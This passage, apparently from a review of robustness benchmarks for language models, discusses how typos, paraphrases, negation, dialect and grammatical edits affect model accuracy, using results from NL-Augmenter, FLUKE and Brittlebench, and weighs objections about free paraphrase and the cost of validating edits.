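GPT-4o mini's performance fell sharply when the problems contained extra context, which Gemini 2.5 Flash handled without trouble. The stronger models among the four coped well with paraphrases, typing noise and formatting, but all four did very badly under conflicting instructions. They also tended to calculate an answer to questions with impossible premises instead of pointing out the problem. Conflicting instructions are a harsher test than rewording because they change the task, but good results on surface edits did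 not predict either failure.

Results don't carry over reliably even between covered levels. Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens or 30% of the words in texts given to GPT-2. The two edits changed the model's output by about the same amount (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a tester who looked only at the output would have taken them for equivalent. But the text with replaced tokens was much less predictable to the model. Its average score was 8.6, compared with 7.4 for the text with replaced words and 3.9 for the unedited text.

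Weaknesses can also combine. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions, some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by about 45%, far more than either edit alone, and the order of the edits affected the result. Testing each level separately would miss such effects, and real messages could plausibly combine a typo with an unfamiliar sentence structure.

### The older models in NL-Augmenter's tests

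Dhole and colleagues also reported how far the scores of four trained models fell, by linguistic level, when a random fifth of each validation set was edited. The table gives the average drop in points for two of the models, a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence implies another and a smaller RoBERTa model that classifies film reviews.

| Level tag | Edits tested on inference | Drop on inference | Drop on film reviews |
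|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 30 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Word-order | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Syntactic | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Morphological | 2 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Character | 1 | 31 | 26 |
| Semantic | 1 | 42 | 3 |

Dhole and colleagues conclude that character and word-form edits hurt the models far more than lexical or syntactic edits do. The lexical average is fairly reliable because it covers 30 edits. Each of the other averages covers only one or two, so it reflects how those particular edits were coded more than the linguistic level they belong to. The single semantic edit lowered scores by 42 points on inference and 3 on film reviews, and these results don't show whether a second semantic edit would behave the same way.

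The lexical edits also altered 64% of the inference items on average, while the semantic edit altered all of them. If the whole drop from the lexical edits came from the altered items, it was about 6.9 points on those items, compared with 4.4 points on all items. This correction only slightly narrows the gap with the semantic edit.

These results give the argument limited support. Drops differ greatly between edits and between tasks, but there are too few edits to say how any neglected level compares with the covered ones.

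### Newer and larger models

The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.4. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tests it with and without extended reasoning, using 100 questions from each dataset and only two edits, keyboard noise and swapped letters. Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-4o, on unedited maths problems from 42% to 90%, but swapped letters lowered it to 70%. The results for edited grammar, discourse markers and dialect come from models released in 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since replaced.

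Experiments with models of different sizes give some idea of what to expect. Otmakhova and colleagues ran three versions of Llama 3.1 on the edited maths problems and measured *U*:

| Edit | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Active to passive | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Singlish | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |

They conclude that scaling improves robustness only to superficial edits. The table supports this for negation, a neglected kind of edit that hardly improved, but the passive, also neglected, improved as much as spelling between the two smaller models. A tester who saw only the spelling results would have expected an 80% reduction for every kind of edit.

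Newer reasoning models may handle negation better, at least in some tasks. GPT-5's *U* was 7 on negated maths problems, compared with 18 for the largest Llama. But its *U* was 23 when the task was to follow instructions, about the same as for the older models. Telling GPT-5 which kind of edit the text contained did not consistently improve its results.

Reasoning also helped little against surface edits in Brittlebench. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on three word-level edits, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the average drop from 2.79 points to 2.38. Their main results for GPT-5 use its minimal reasoning setting, which may be one reason its score fell so much on Brittlebench and so little on FLUKE's maths problems.

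If a future model answers every edited and unedited maths problem correctly, its *U* will be zero at every level. That would be evidence of robustness on school maths, but testers could no longer use the benchmark to compare levels. They would need harder questions, with edits that suit them. A perfect score on edited arithmetic would not show that the model could follow a contract whose definitions had been moved to the end.

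### Whether free paraphrase covers the gaps

Someone who accepts these results might still argue that a suite only needs to add free paraphrase. A language model can rewrite a question in any way, so its paraphrases should eventually include passives, clefts, new connectives and everything else. On this view, Claude Opus 4.5's small loss from paraphrase suggests that its losses would also be small at all the neglected levels.

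A free paraphrase rarely produces any particular structure, so a serious weakness with that structure may barely change overall accuracy. Suppose 2% of rewrites contain a new passive and the model fails on 30% of those questions after answering the originals correctly. In 1,000 questions there would be 20 new passives and six extra errors, so accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points.

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small drops after paraphrasing. Models may be more robust to free rewording, or GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions more standard and closer to the text that models handle best. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher on the paraphrased questions, which fits the second explanation. People who write in dialect or in a hurry are unlikely to standardize their wording in this way.

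In Brittlebench, the drops from three kinds of paraphrase (new wording, new sentence structure and free rewriting) were within 1.5 points of one another for each model. Models may react to all three in the same way, or the three prompts may have led GPT-4o to make similar changes.

A paraphrase must keep the meaning, so it can't test whether a model detects an added "not" or a changed fact. Rewriting a question in isolation also won't turn a request into a hint that depends on the situation, or move a definition 30 pages away from the clause that uses it.

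### Whether people can check higher-level edits

Another objection is that higher-level edits are harder to check than typos. If most of these edits are faulty, a test suite limited to typos and synonyms may be the best practical option.

The table gives FLUKE's figures for the percentage of GPT-4o's edits that Otmakhova and colleagues kept after annotators judged each one for correctness and fluency.

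| Edit | Kept |
|---|---|
| Casual style | 93% |
| Singlish | 86% |
| Added conjunction | 84% |
| Active to passive | 76% |
| Synonyms and other word changes | 75% |
| Negation | 73% |
| Discourse markers | 63% |
| Compound words | 61% |
| Swapped grammatical roles | 59% |
| Derived words | 50% |

Annotators accepted passives and negations about as often as word substitutions, so the objection doesn't hold for them. They accepted dialect changes even more often, although only annotators from Singapore judged the Singlish texts. These figures cover short texts, mostly single sentences or a few lines of dialogue, so they don't show that anyone could check edits to fifty-page documents at a similar cost.

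The objection is stronger for discourse markers and word building, where agreement between annotators was also low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.22 for discourse markers and 0.14 for derived words, compared with 0.53 for casual style. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that this statistic doesn't suit their design, in which different people judged different items, and point out that the majority on a typical item was large. Even so, edits that annotators disagree about need to be judged by more people.

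Validation also affected which levels FLUKE tested. For maths and instructions, FLUKE used only tests that kept more than 70% of their edits after validation, which excluded the four tests in the table's bottom rows. Discourse markers therefore went untested in the two tasks closest to how people use chatbots, for the same reason they are rare in the libraries.

Discarding faulty edits is cheaper than the objection suggests. Annotation for the four classification tasks cost €7,233 and produced about 6,800 items, or a little over one euro per item. A tester would need about 137 drafts to get 100 usable items for negation, and about 159 for discourse markers.
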